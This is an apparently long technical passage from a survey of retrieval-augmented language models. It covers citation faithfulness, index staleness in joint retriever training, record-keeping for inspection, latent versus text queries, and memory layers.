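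These are raw rates, so they include citations that might have appeared without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control run in which nothing was planted. The control matters most for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. If any later citation of such a passage counts, the control rate is 100%, so the 79% to 90% Khan and Bhuyan measured after planting is a decrease.

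The control rate is zero for relevant passages that had gone uncited, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set drawn from web text. The two experiments used different models, planted phrases and counting rules, so the gap between 57% and 14.0% doesn't show that models have improved.

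In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead but gave the same answer. The citation was unreliable, but the answer may still have come from the article about Ledger, which remained in the prompt. Planting words only tests what determines the citation, but what determines the answer can be tested by editing a fact.

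Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, including Search-R1, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None was clearly better than the original at resisting planted words, and one, R-Search, had slightly higher rates on all four sets. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. The agents received passages from BM25 instead of searching themselves, so the result applies only to how they cite.

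Checking whether a source supports a claim doesn't reveal where the claim came from. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the four larger readers attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims that came from parametric knowledge. A standard automatic checker could not separate these claims from the others, scoring close to 0.5 for all six readers. One possible explanation, from *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), is that a separate process inside the network can use simple cues to produce the citation in parallel with the answer.

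In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a system was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the passages that people had marked as evidence. Yet removing one of the cited passages had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited passages changed the answer or the citations. This is a single example, and the citations can change even if the answer didn't depend on the removed passage.

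Commercial research agents are mostly checked on whether their sources support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks test this, and that such systems scored between 78% and 94% on one of them. These checks help someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, but they don't show what caused the system to produce it, which someone would need to know to repair a wrong answer or tell whether deleting a passage would change it.

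Giving a model passages before it answers seems to improve how well its sources support the answer. Asai and colleagues cite earlier findings that systems with retrieved evidence give more accurate citations than systems that answer first and look for sources afterwards. Readable passages therefore do have the advantage that designers claim, but this doesn't make the citations faithful.

### What joint training changes

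Once joint training ends, a developer can freeze the retriever. An inspector can then run leave-one-out, ContextCite or MIRAGE on the reader for any saved question and set of passages, exactly as with a fixed retriever, because none of these methods uses the retriever's training history. Direct evidence is scarcer, since the recent citation experiments used separately built retrievers. Atlas provides the index swap and the earlier test in which Izacard and colleagues removed leaked exam questions and reran the reader.

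| Method | On a jointly trained system | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior shares | Equally exact if the reader processes passages separately | Arithmetic |
| Attention weights | Same calculation, but agreement with the retriever may be trained in | Inferred |
| Leave-one-out, ContextCite, MIRAGE | Equally applicable to passages already retrieved | Inferred |
| Editing a fact | Equally applicable if the inspector edits after retrieval | Inferred |
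| Swapping the index | Works, but also changes which passages the retriever returns | Measured on Atlas |

Tracing becomes harder when the inspector also wants to know how a passage affected the search. Suppose the system in the three-passage example returns only the top two, A and B, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The chance of the right output is then 0.29. Taking B away from the reader leaves only A and lowers the chance to 0.10. Deleting B from the store and searching again brings in C, and the chance falls only to 0.13. Both are reasonable measures of B's effect, but only the second includes its effect on which other passages the search returns.

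That difference exists with fixed retrievers too. Joint training adds another difference, because B may have shaped the retriever. If B had been missing during training, the retriever would have learned to prefer C to A. In the example, one training step without B would raise the chance from 0.13 to about 0.14, and further steps on the same question would push it towards 0.20. An inspector who deletes B after training can't observe this effect without retraining the system.

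In agentic search, removing a passage and running a new search can have very different effects. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from an agent's search results and let the agent continue from that point. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. A passage naming Linda Lingle as governor didn't mention her party, so a reader given only the question and that passage could not have answered, but the agent needed her name for its next query.

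Across 23,322 such observations, how much a document helped a reader on its own had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its effect on the continued search. About 36% of the documents helped the search but did not help the reader on their own. Some of these only saved a search step or improved the next query, so removing them may not have changed the answer. The retriever was also fixed, using BM25 and a separately trained reranker, so the experiment is an analogy for joint training. Nobody has measured whether the gap between the two measures would be as large when a trained retriever chooses again.

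Joint training can also make two pieces of evidence look independent when they aren't. If a retriever was trained by attention distillation, its ranking should agree with the reader's attention because training rewarded that agreement. Finding that they agree shows that training worked, but gives no independent evidence of which passage mattered. The same applies to leave-one-out scores when the retriever was trained with LOOP. Agreement would be more informative if the retriever had never received feedback from the reader, although both could still share biases from similar training text.

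The reader's scores remain usable on their own. When Izacard and colleagues trained Atlas's retriever on attention, they blocked the gradient so that this part of the training changed only the retriever. An inspector should check the result with a measure that was not the training target. In a system trained on attention, for example, the inspector could edit facts in the retrieved passage and see whether the output changes.

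Parametric knowledge also makes a passage's influence harder to trace. Izacard and colleagues used Wikipedia and web text both to train Atlas and to fill its index, so the reader may have learned facts from the same passages that it later retrieves. If removing such a passage doesn't change the output, the inspector can't tell whether the reader didn't use it or used it but could have produced the same answer without it. Joint training on the store makes this overlap more likely in principle, but most readers have already been trained on Wikipedia before anyone connects them to a retriever, and Abbas and colleagues found parametric answers in ordinary systems with separately built parts. Whether joint training raises or lowers the rate of parametric answers is an open question, since a reader that can always look up a fact may have less need to learn it.

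Designers can also build checks into a jointly trained system. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, trained a single model to find evidence for FEVER claims and label them true, false or unverifiable. The model builds candidate texts that combine the claim, the evidence and a possible label, then picks the label whose candidate is closest to the claim in embedding space. This distance is part of the decision, and an unusually large one can indicate that the result is unreliable. An inspector can also look up training examples with similar patterns of differences between claim and evidence, a method called exemplar auditing.

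A small distance still doesn't show whether the model's label would change without the evidence, and a similar training example may not have caused the decision. Schmaltz and Beam tested the effect of evidence more directly, using a set of claims for which other researchers had rewritten some of the evidence so that the correct label changed. If the model's label changes when only the evidence changes, the model can't be relying on the claim's wording alone.

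## What is lost when the retriever changes during training?

Methods for tracing a passage's influence start from a question and the passages retrieved for it. During joint training, those passages depend on the retriever's current parameters and the older parameters used to build the index. If the developer saves neither, an inspector can later examine only the finished system, which may retrieve different passages for the same question.

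### Why the index goes stale

A stored embedding is the document encoder's output for one passage at one moment in training. After a training step changes the encoder, the same passage would get a slightly different embedding, but the index still holds the old one. Query embeddings stay current because the system computes new ones for each batch of a few hundred examples. Re-embedding 13 million passages after every step would be far too slow, so the index is stale from the first update.

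In REALM (2020), Guu and colleagues refreshed the passage index during pre-training by running two jobs in parallel. The trainer sent a copy of its parameters to an index builder and went on training. The builder re-embedded all the passages with the copied parameters, returned the new index and started on the next copy. Each round took about 500 training steps, so an index was about 500 steps out of date when it arrived and about 1,000 when it was replaced. Pre-training lasted 200,000 steps, so the system used roughly 400 indexes.

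REALM rescored its candidate passages with the current parameters, so an outdated embedding could make the search miss a useful passage but could not distort the scores of the passages it retrieved.

Guu and colleagues also ran pre-training with refreshes 30 times less often, about once every 15,000 steps. Exact match on Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. The share of questions with the answer among the top five passages, measured before fine-tuning, fell from 38.5% to 15.1%. Without joint pre-training, these figures were 31.3% and 13.9%. Rare refreshes therefore removed nearly all the improvement in retrieval and made answers less accurate than with no joint pre-training. The experiment compares only two refresh rates, so it doesn't show how much staleness a system can tolerate. Guu and colleagues suspected that refreshing more often than every 500 steps would have helped.

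### What a refresh costs

Izacard and colleagues worked out the cost of refreshing for Atlas in 2022. They assumed that running a network on one passage takes computation proportional to the network's size. Embedding the whole store then costs $N \times P_{\text{retr}}$, where N is the number of passages and $P_{\text{retr}}$ is the number of parameters in the retriever. A training step costs $4 \times B \times K \times P_{\text{LM}}$, where B is the number of examples in a batch, K is the number of passages per example and $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the size of the reader. The factor 4 covers the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and some repeated work that saves memory. Rebuilding the index every R steps therefore adds this fraction to the cost of training:

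$$\text{overhead}=\frac{N\times P_{\text{retr}}}{4\times B\times K\times P_{\text{LM}}\times R}$$

Atlas's retriever was about 1/25 the size of its 3-billion-parameter reader, so the fraction simplifies to N/(100 × B × K × R). With 37 million passages, batches of 64, 20 passages per example and a rebuild every 1,000 steps, the overhead is 29%, which is the source of the earlier 30% estimate. Rebuilding every 500 steps, as in REALM, would double it to 58%. If the store held 350 million passages, the size of the web collection that Atlas also used, rebuilding every 1,000 steps would take 2.7 times as much computation as the training itself.

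Rebuilding the index adds the most compute relative to training when fine-tuning runs are short. Atlas's 64-example runs lasted 50 steps with a batch size of 32. With 20 passages per example, rebuilding the index once would take nearly 12 times as much compute as the entire run.

A method that takes less computation is to fetch more passages than the reader needs, embed them again with the current encoder and keep the best. Re-ranking ten times as many passages as the reader receives adds about 10% to the computation. In Atlas's fine-tuning tests, re-ranking the top 100 gave average scores of 44.7 with 64 examples and 51.6 with 1,024, almost the same as the 44.1 and 51.7 from updating the full index. But re-ranking can't recover a passage that the stale index ranked below the top 100. Izacard and colleagues suggest checking where the chosen passages stood in the stale ranking. If many came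 from near the bottom of the 100, the stale index has probably ranked other useful passages too low to be fetched, and it needs rebuilding. For their final models, they combined re-ranking with a rebuild every 2,500 steps, or about four indexes over 10,000 steps of pre-training.

### How an update changes a choice

Suppose the index holds two passages with embeddings a = (0.9, 0.1) and b = (0.8, 0.6), and the query's embedding is (1, 0). Training then moves the query embedding to (0.8, 0.6). The table shows what happens if the passage embeddings stay fixed and if the document encoder rotates them by the same angle as the query embedding.

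| Query | Passages | Score of a | Score of b | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: (1, 0) | Old: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.80 | a |
| New: (0.8, 0.6) | Old: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.78 | 1.00 | b |
| New: (0.8, 0.6) | New: (0.66, 0.62) and (0.28, 0.96) | 0.90 | 0.80 | a |

If the developer trained only the query encoder, the middle row gives the result after the update. The passages didn't move, so the choice changed from a to b because the query moved, and anyone can check this with the arithmetic above. If both encoders were training, the middle row shows the effect of a stale index. The retriever would choose a both before and after the update, but the new query encoder searching the old index gets b. An inspector who found b in the training log could not reproduce that choice with either version of the retriever alone.

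Most updates to both encoders won't be pure rotations, and then there may be no single answer to how much of a change in ranking came from the query and how much from the passages. Suppose the passages had moved to a = (0.7, 0.2) and b = (0.9, 0.5) instead. With the new query, b wins by 0.34, whereas a used to win by 0.10, so the gap has shifted by 0.44 in favour of b. The query accounts for 0.32 of that shift if the inspector changes it before the passages, but only 0.14 if the inspector changes it after them. Either change alone would have been enough to replace a with b.

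The last row of the table is another case of rotated embeddings keeping their scores, so comparing raw embeddings from two checkpoints is misleading. Rotations aren't the only changes of this kind. For any invertible matrix M, multiplying every passage embedding by M and every query embedding by the inverse of M's transpose leaves all the inner products as they were:

$$(M^{-\top}q)^\top(Md)=q^\top M^{-1}M\,d=q^\top d$$

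An inspector therefore has to align the two sets of embeddings before treating a difference as a change in how the retriever ranks passages. The usual method, Procrustes analysis, finds the rotation that brings one set as close as possible to the other, and any remaining difference may be a real change. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fits for pairs of distinct models, and in every pair the best rotation left a mismatch of at least 56% of the size of the target embeddings. Successive checkpoints of one retriever probably match much more closely, but comparing their ranked lists of passages for a fixed set of questions is still safer, because rankings need no alignment.

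### What the inspector no longer has

Every passage that the reader processed in training helped to set its weights. RETRO's saved neighbours are a record of those passages, but REALM retrieved its passages during training. Each batch had 512 examples with up to seven passages each, besides the empty null document, for a total of up to about 717 million retrievals over the run. The final index can't show which passages those were. Unless someone logged the retrievals, an inspector who suspects that the reader learned from an unreliable page can check whether the store contained it, but not whether the reader received it.

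Repeating an old retrieval is also harder because it requires both the parameters from that step and the index in use at the time. Even rerunning the training with the same code and data might not reproduce the sequence of indexes, because each index went into use when the builder finished it, which depended on the speed of the machines.

Interpretation tools can go out of date too. A sparse autoencoder, or a small classifier trained to detect some property in one checkpoint's embeddings, may give wrong results on the next checkpoint's. The results of behavioural tests can also stop holding as training continues. In Zhou and Chen's experiment with R3 on health claims, early gains for two other readers had become losses by the end of training, so a developer who tested early would have wrongly concluded that the improvement carried over.

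### Keeping a record

Logging retrievals takes little storage. Four bytes are enough to number any of REALM's 13 million passages, so a list of all 717 million retrievals would take about 3 gigabytes, and the scores would take about as much again. The developer also has to keep the text of the store, since a passage number is useless without it. A log shows what the reader received, but an inspector who wants to know anything else, such as what the retriever would have returned for a different wording, needs the parameters.

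Saving the parameters takes much more space. REALM had about 330 million of them, or 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, so saving them at every one of 200,000 steps would take around 260 terabytes. Saving them only at each index refresh is more practical, and would take about 530 gigabytes for 400 refreshes. The indexes are larger. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) report a 31-gigabyte index for 21 million Wikipedia passages in *Semi-Parametric Retrieval via Binary Bag-of-Tokens Index*, so 400 indexes of that size would take about 12 terabytes. The developer could keep only the parameters and rebuild an index when someone asks for it, which would take about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

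These figures are small compared with the resources needed to train a large model, so records are missing mostly because saving them isn't standard practice. Saved versions let an inspector reproduce old retrievals, but explaining each one still requires the same imperfect tools used on a fixed neural retriever.

### Keeping the stored embeddings still

Query-side training uses one index for the whole run, so if the retriever chooses differently at two checkpoints, the change comes from the query encoder, as in the middle row of the earlier table. In Atlas, this method reduced accuracy little or not at all on average. CLaRa also keeps its stored vectors frozen while the query side trains.

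Another option is to let the document encoder change but keep its new embeddings compatible with the old ones. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) describes this approach for search systems that replace one embedding model with another. Training constrains the new model's query embeddings to stay comparable with the stored ones, so the stored documents don't have to be embedded again. In joint training, such a constraint could keep an index usable for longer, and might do the same for an inspector's probes.

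Compatibility can reduce accuracy, because many of these methods force the new embeddings to line up strictly with the old ones. *Prototype Perturbation* shifts the old targets slightly to loosen this constraint and help the new model separate items better. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) argues that matching weaker or noisier old embeddings can destroy the improvements in the new ones, and that the constraint can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. The second problem is less of an obstacle in joint training, where the retriever is being trained anyway. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) requires the designer to choose the type of representation before the system is first deployed and keep to it afterwards.

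The loss of accuracy may be a serious drawback for joint training. Developers train the document encoder so that the reader's feedback can move the passages' embeddings, and a strict constraint would prevent much of that movement. A developer who wants the embeddings to stay nearly still could train only the query encoder, which is simpler.

### An index with no learned parameters

SiDR, the retriever behind R3, solves the problem differently. Its index records only which tokens each passage contains, with a 1 for every token present and a 0 for the rest. No neural network takes part in building it, so training can't make it stale. The query encoder gives each token in its vocabulary a learned weight, and a passage's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it contains:

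$$f(q,p)=\sum_{t\in p}w_t(q)$$

The passage "Sauron is the main bad guy" scored zero under BM25 for the query "villain lord rings". With SiDR, the query encoder might give "bad" a weight of 0.4 and "guy" a weight of 0.7, although neither word is in the query. The passage would then score at least 1.1. Between two checkpoints, only the query's weights can change. The inspector can list the tokens whose weights went up or down, but can't explain why the network changed them.

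To make such an index work, Zhou and colleagues trained the encoders to match queries and passages in three ways: learned weights with learned weights, a query's learned weights with a passage's plain tokens, and a query's plain tokens with a passage's learned weights. The token index for Wikipedia took 1 hour to build on a CPU and used 2 gigabytes, compared with 30 hours on a GPU and 31 gigabytes for an index of embeddings.

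The saving comes with somewhat lower retrieval quality. The table below shows the share of Natural Questions for which the top passage contained the answer, and the average ranking score (out of 100) on 12 BEIR datasets that SiDR had not been trained on.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | BEIR average |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.7% | 41.1 |
| SiDR, token index only | 39.8% | 32.5 |
| SiDR, token index, top 20 re-ranked | 49.5% | 39.6 |
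| SiDR, token index, top 100 re-ranked | 50.3% | 43.4 |
| SiDR, index of embeddings | 49.1% | 44.7 |

On familiar questions, embedding and re-ranking just 20 passages per query makes up the loss. On unfamiliar material, the token index alone does worse than BM25 on most of the sets. Zhou and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that an index without learned parameters works less well when the subject changes, and that the creators of many BEIR sets used BM25 to build them. A developer working with unusual documents would probably need to re-rank the top 100 passages. Re-ranking uses learned embeddings for the passages, but the system computes them with the current parameters, so they are never stale.

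Zhou and Chen used this arrangement in R3 and compared it with rebuilding an index. They tested three ways of searching for new passages in the second half of training. The first searched the token index and re-ranked the top 20, the second skipped the re-ranking, and the third used an ordinary index of embeddings, rebuilt three times, about every 5,000 steps. The version with rebuilding improved accuracy somewhat but ended well behind full R3. Re-ranking made a large difference on health claims but only a small one on Natural Questions.

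Zhou and Chen blame the stale index for the poor result, which fits what happened with REALM, but the comparison also changed the retriever. The version with rebuilding started from DPR because SiDR's much longer embeddings would not fit on their hardware. The two retrievers had similar accuracy before training (34.9% for DPR and 34.4% for SiDR on Natural Questions, and 64.5% and 63.5% on health claims), so DPR's starting accuracy does not explain the poor result, though DPR may improve less with this kind of training. The index was also rebuilt only a tenth as often as REALM's. The experiment is good evidence that the token index works for joint training with a frozen reader, but weaker evidence that it would beat an index rebuilt every 500 steps.

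### Freezing the result, and replacing a fixed retriever

If the developer freezes the retriever after joint training and rebuilds the index with the final document encoder, the system is then as stable as one whose retriever never trained with the reader. But the finished system contains no record of how the retriever and reader changed during training.

Fixed pipelines also go through versions, as developers replace their embedding models with better ones. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that moving everything that depends on an embedding to a new version often takes months or even quarters. It describes a learned linear map that turns new embeddings into approximations of the previous version, and reports no loss in tests with live users.

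*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes a similar map for search, which translates the new model's queries so that they can search the old index. In its tests on text, simple maps recovered 95% to 99% of the results that a full rebuild would have given. Zhao and colleagues argue that a map should instead be compared with leaving the old model in place, because it is only worth using if it does better. When they replaced the small model MiniLM with bge-base, the share of relevant passages in the top 10 rose from 83.4% to 88.1%. A map would have needed 94.7% of the new model's performance to equal the old one, and the best of five kinds reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, maps beat the old model for only one pair, two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, by less than half a percentage point.

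The two sets of results differ so much partly because the tasks differ. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted how many of the new model's nearest neighbours the map recovered. In most of their tests, Zhao and colleagues used real search queries with passages that people had judged relevant, which is closer to how retrieval systems are used.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a gradual replacement, in which the old index proposes 50 passages and the new model embeds and re-ranks them. For the same pair of models, this came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's performance after embedding 26% of the store. Every finished replacement still had to embed the whole store. Until then, the choice of passage depends on both models, as it does with a stale index in joint training. The system also searches the passages it has already embedded with the new model, and these depend partly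 on earlier users' questions. The same question can therefore retrieve different passages on Monday and on Friday, even though nobody has edited the store or trained anything. To repeat Monday's search, an inspector would need both models and a list of the passages embedded with the new model by then.

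## Does it matter whether queries and memories are text or vectors?

It matters, but readable text is good evidence only if the next part of the system uses it. An unreadable vector is much easier to check if someone can trace it to a source document.

The table sorts recent systems by whether a person can read the query and whether a person can read what the search returns. The query here is whatever the user or the reader passes to the search.

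| | Retrieved item is text | Retrieved item is a vector |
|---|---|---|
| **Query is text** | Search-R1 (2025) and similar search agents | Engram (2026) |
| **Query is a vector** | LatentRAG (2026), LatentGraphMem (2026) | CLaRa (2025), memory layers, learned sparse attention |

Engram and LatentGraphMem are mixed cases. Engram computes an address from the text instead of writing a query, and LatentGraphMem searches with vectors but outputs its selection as text.

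### Agents that write their own queries

Search-R1's reader writes some reasoning before each query it sends to a fixed search engine. The reward depends on the final answer, so nobody has to label good queries. Because the search engine is fixed, training affects retrieval only through the words the reader writes.

Zheng and Worring used Search-R1 as a baseline for LatentRAG. Both systems had 7-billion-parameter readers and used the same small embedding model. Zheng and Worring averaged the results over seven question sets.

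| System | Questions answered correctly | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.8% | 0.20 s |
| One search, using the question itself | 25.7% | 0.36 s |
| Search-R1, written queries | 42.5% | 5.37 s |
| LatentRAG, vector queries | 43.5% | 0.59 s |
| LatentRAG, vector queries translated into text | 43.5% | 1.97 s |

Better queries don't account for all of Search-R1's 16.8-point gain over a single search, because the reader in the first two rows had no training for this task. Searching repeatedly also helps by itself. Iter-RetGen, which searches repeatedly without training, reached 30.3%.

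Search-R1 writes its queries as text, so an inspector can read each one, run it again, change a word or send it to another search engine. When Zheng and Worring ran the same trained reader with five embedding models, its average score stayed between 41.1% and 44.1%. An inspector could even use BM25, in which each word adds a known amount to the score. The search engine is never trained with the reader, so it can't learn a private code that only the two share, although the reader could learn that certain odd phrasings work well with that engine.

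A query may not show why the reader wrote it. Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born, and the reader's first search is for the birthplace of a named person. The name probably came from the reader's weights, and it may be wrong. The reader's written reasoning may explain the choice, but the same model generates that reasoning and can leave out what determined the query.

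### Queries that nobody writes out

Writing out reasoning and queries takes about 90% of Search-R1's running time, because the reader has to produce them one token at a time. LatentRAG avoids this by adding a fixed set of placeholder tokens to the reader's input and processing them together. Hidden states at some of these positions replace the written reasoning, and others replace the query. A small connecting network passes the query states to an embedding model, which turns them into one query embedding that is used to retrieve ordinary passages.

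Zheng and Worring trained LatentRAG on recorded Search-R1 searches that had led to a correct answer. It was about as accurate as Search-R1 and took a ninth of the time. With another embedding model, E5, it did somewhat worse, at 42.4% against 44.1%. The speed gives developers a strong reason to stop using written queries. Zheng and Worring ask whether information retrieval should be redesigned for AI agents, which don't need to search in words.

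LatentRAG can translate its vectors back into text. During training, the reader learns to reconstruct the written reasoning and query that each set of vectors replaced. Even with translation, LatentRAG takes 63% less time than Search-R1. The translation depends only on the vectors, so a developer could save them and translate only the searches someone wants to inspect.

However, the search does not use this text. One network turns the query vectors into an embedding, another turns them into words, and each may use information that the other ignores. Training also rewards the translation for matching what Search-R1 wrote, even if LatentRAG's search finds something else. LatentRAG retrieved only 59% of the documents that Search-R1 did. That isn't necessarily a fault, since LatentRAG's searches found the answer slightly more often (61.3%, compared with 60.2%). But a sensible translation could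 be closer to the query Search-R1 would have written than to the one LatentRAG used. To check, an inspector could run the translated query through the original retriever and see whether it finds the same passages as the vectors did.

Learning to translate also made LatentRAG more accurate. Without that part of the training, its average fell from 43.5% to 40.6%, so developers may be able to gain some readability without losing accuracy.

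Vector queries tie the reader to its retriever, because changing the embedding model means retraining at least the connecting network. That retraining needs little data. With 5,000 questions, the adapted system averaged 42.9%, while a whole system trained from scratch on the same number averaged 30.2%. Still, an inspector can't simply send LatentRAG's query to a second search engine for comparison.

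Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* that a retriever trained mainly on its final ranking can learn shortcuts, so that its hidden reasoning steps add nothing useful. Their retriever, RGLT, also uses placeholder tokens but divides them into stages that correspond to steps of reasoning written by another language model. Each stage must contain enough information to reconstruct the written steps up to that point.

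Training also pushes each hidden stage to affect the ranking as the written step does. If a written step doubles the odds of the right document over a misleading one, the hidden stage should double them too. Zhou, Yu and colleagues report that RGLT beats strong baselines on three benchmarks that require reasoning. An inspector could search with the embedding from each stage and see where the ranking changes. That would be more direct evidence than a translation, since the retriever's purpose is to rank documents. It would not show that the retriever reached its ranking for the reasons the other model wrote down.

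### Documents compressed into vectors

CLaRa replaces both the query and the documents with vectors. Its compressor is a language model, usually Mistral-7B, with a small set of added weights. CLaRa divides documents into chunks of 256 tokens and appends several learned memory tokens to each chunk. The compressor's final hidden states at the memory tokens then replace the chunk's text. With 16-fold compression, each chunk becomes 16 vectors.

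This shortens the reader's input but uses more storage. Each vector in Mistral-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a chunk's 16 vectors have 65,536. At two bytes per number, they take about 130 kilobytes, while the chunk's text would take about one.

CLaRa trains its compressor on about 2 million Wikipedia documents, using paraphrases, questions and answers written by another language model. The compressor and reader learn to produce the answers and paraphrases from the vectors alone. This encourages the compressor to keep facts that someone might ask about, rather than the exact wording. CLaRa freezes the compressor before joint training.

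For each question, an ordinary retriever first finds 20 documents. A trainable query network, which starts as a copy of the compressor, turns the question into vectors of the same form as the compressed documents. The reader then receives the five documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's. The reader's error in predicting the answer trains both the query network and the reader.

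CLaRa passes its gradient through the selection step with the same straight-through method as Stochastic RAG, but without the added noise. It picks the highest-scoring document, excludes it from later picks, and repeats until it has five. The score of an unselected document can also change, because the gradient uses that document's vectors to estimate whether including it would have helped, even though the reader never processed it. As with DRO, documents outside the first 20 are not considered.

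*CLaRa* presents this as learning without relevance labels, and its training objective doesn't use any. But the designers used labels to build each training set of 20 documents, combining those already labelled as relevant with others, so there was always something useful to find.

The main comparison is between CLaRa and DRO, the jointly trained system that gives its reader five passages as text. Both systems use Mistral-7B, and CLaRa uses 16-fold compression. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

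| | F1, Natural Questions | F1, average of four sets | Exact match, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO, text | 51.0 | 42.0 | 36.6% |
| CLaRa, vectors | 50.9 | 40.3 | 31.7% |

The text of *CLaRa* claims a score of 51.4 on Natural Questions, ahead of DRO, but its results table gives 50.9, slightly below DRO. *CLaRa* takes its DRO figures from DRO's paper, so the test conditions may have differed. CLaRa does nearly as well as DRO on F1 with a much shorter input, but clearly worse on exact match. Generating an answer takes 0.50 seconds with CLaRa's vectors and 1.29 seconds with the full text.

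Nobody can read CLaRa's vectors, but each set comes from a known piece of text. REALM (Guu et al., 2020) distinguished memories tied to documents, like its own, from memories that consist of unnamed vectors. CLaRa's memories are tied to documents, so an inspector can look up the 20 candidates and the five selected, read the originals, and remove one document's vectors to see whether the answer changes. The inspector can also edit a fact, but must do so in the text and then compress it again.

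However, the reader received compressed vectors rather than the original text. An inspector can check what the vectors preserve by having the reader write a paraphrase from them. At 16-fold compression with Mistral-7B, these paraphrases kept 55% to 60% of the names, dates and other entities in the originals. One original describes a helicopter-based laser system for finding sea mines that lets smaller ships take part in minehunting missions. Its heading mentions the US 5th Fleet. The paraphrase omits the smaller ships and turns the heading into a claim that the system enables the fleet to carry out these missions.

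Such an error is hard to interpret. The vectors may have lost a fact, or the paraphrase may have omitted one that they still contain. The reader can also supply a missing fact from its own weights. The word list for CLaRa's query vectors is also hard to interpret. It included the helpful "NFL" and "Oklahoma", but also "Howard", "Neil" and "Kentucky", which have no obvious connection to the question.

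The compressor's training also affects which documents the query network learns to choose, so an inspector who examined only the joint training would miss one cause of those choices. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the labelled documents placed among the 20 candidates, CLaRa ranked 82.5% of the labelled documents in its top five. This fell to 47.9% when the designers first gave the compressor extra training on answering questions. They suggest that the extra training makes the vectors capture local details at the expense of a document's overall meaning.

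Another result suggests that some of CLaRa's answers depend little on the documents. On the same question set, with four-fold compression, 43.1% of its answers exactly matched the reference. But GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, gave them an average score of only 5.5 out of 100 for support from the retrieved documents. Mistral-7B included the right answer in 38.5% of its responses without any documents, so parametric knowledge may explain many of CLaRa's correct answers. The judge may also handle very short answers badly. An inspector could learn more by running CLaRa's own reader on the same questions without the documents.

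### Memories without a document

The unnamed vectors that Guu and colleagues had in mind are in memory layers, which are large tables of keys and values inside a language model. At each token, the model uses its hidden state as a query, finds the keys that match best and adds a weighted mix of their values to its calculation. Training adjusts the keys and values along with the rest of the model. There is no separate index to become outdated, but the values don't correspond to any source text.

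Comparing every token with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, by Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), solves this by splitting the query into two halves and combining each key from two shorter ones:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=q_1^\top a_i+q_2^\top b_j$$

Two sets of 1,024 short keys form about 1.05 million combinations, each with its own value, but the layer computes only 2,048 inner products. To find the best 32 combinations, it takes the best 32 keys from each set and compares the 1,024 sums they can form. The search is exact because a key outside the top 32 of its set can't be part of any of the best 32 combinations.

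In 2019, a 12-layer model with such a memory beat a 24-layer model without one and ran about twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale*, published by Meta researchers in December 2024, extended the design to 128 billion memory parameters. The paper reported better results than ordinary models trained with more than twice the computation, especially on factual questions.

An inspector can list the memory-layer slots that contributed at each token, with their exact weights, much as with kNN-LM. The inspector can also switch a slot off or collect the texts that use it most. But each kNN-LM entry points to a place in the training text, whereas a slot may combine traces of many unrelated facts, so there is no document to check for errors or delete.

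Some facts can still be localised to a degree. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught a model new facts by changing only the slots that those facts used unusually heavily. The model's score on Natural Questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training changed all the weights. This suggests that a small group of slots can hold new facts without disturbing most of the old ones, but it doesn't make any single slot readable.

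Learned sparse attention also selects vectors inside the model, but it chooses among the tokens already in the input. In ordinary attention, each token can draw on every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V3.2-Exp in September 2025 with a small scoring network that picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token input. Native Sparse Attention, an earlier DeepSeek design from the same year, selects whole blocks of tokens.

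DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp's scoring network to match the main model's attention weights, much as attention distillation trains Atlas's retriever. The error in predicting text trains only the main model. V3.2-Exp scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the same as its predecessor, which uses full attention. It scored slightly higher or lower on other tests.

Here an inspector can trace each selection to a word in the input, which is more useful than tracing it to an unnamed slot. A token left out at one layer also can't contribute directly at that layer, but it may still have an indirect influence through other tokens, the same problem that limits attention weights as evidence. Inspection is also difficult in practice because the model has 61 layers and each can select 2,048 tokens, so a single new word may involve about 125,000 selections.

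### A readable address for unreadable content

Engram, which DeepSeek published in January 2026, uses a fixed rule to choose what to look up. It takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text and turns each sequence into several table addresses with a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same number for the same input. Those addresses hold vectors learned in training. A learned gate then compares the vectors with the model's current hidden state and sets how much of them the model uses.

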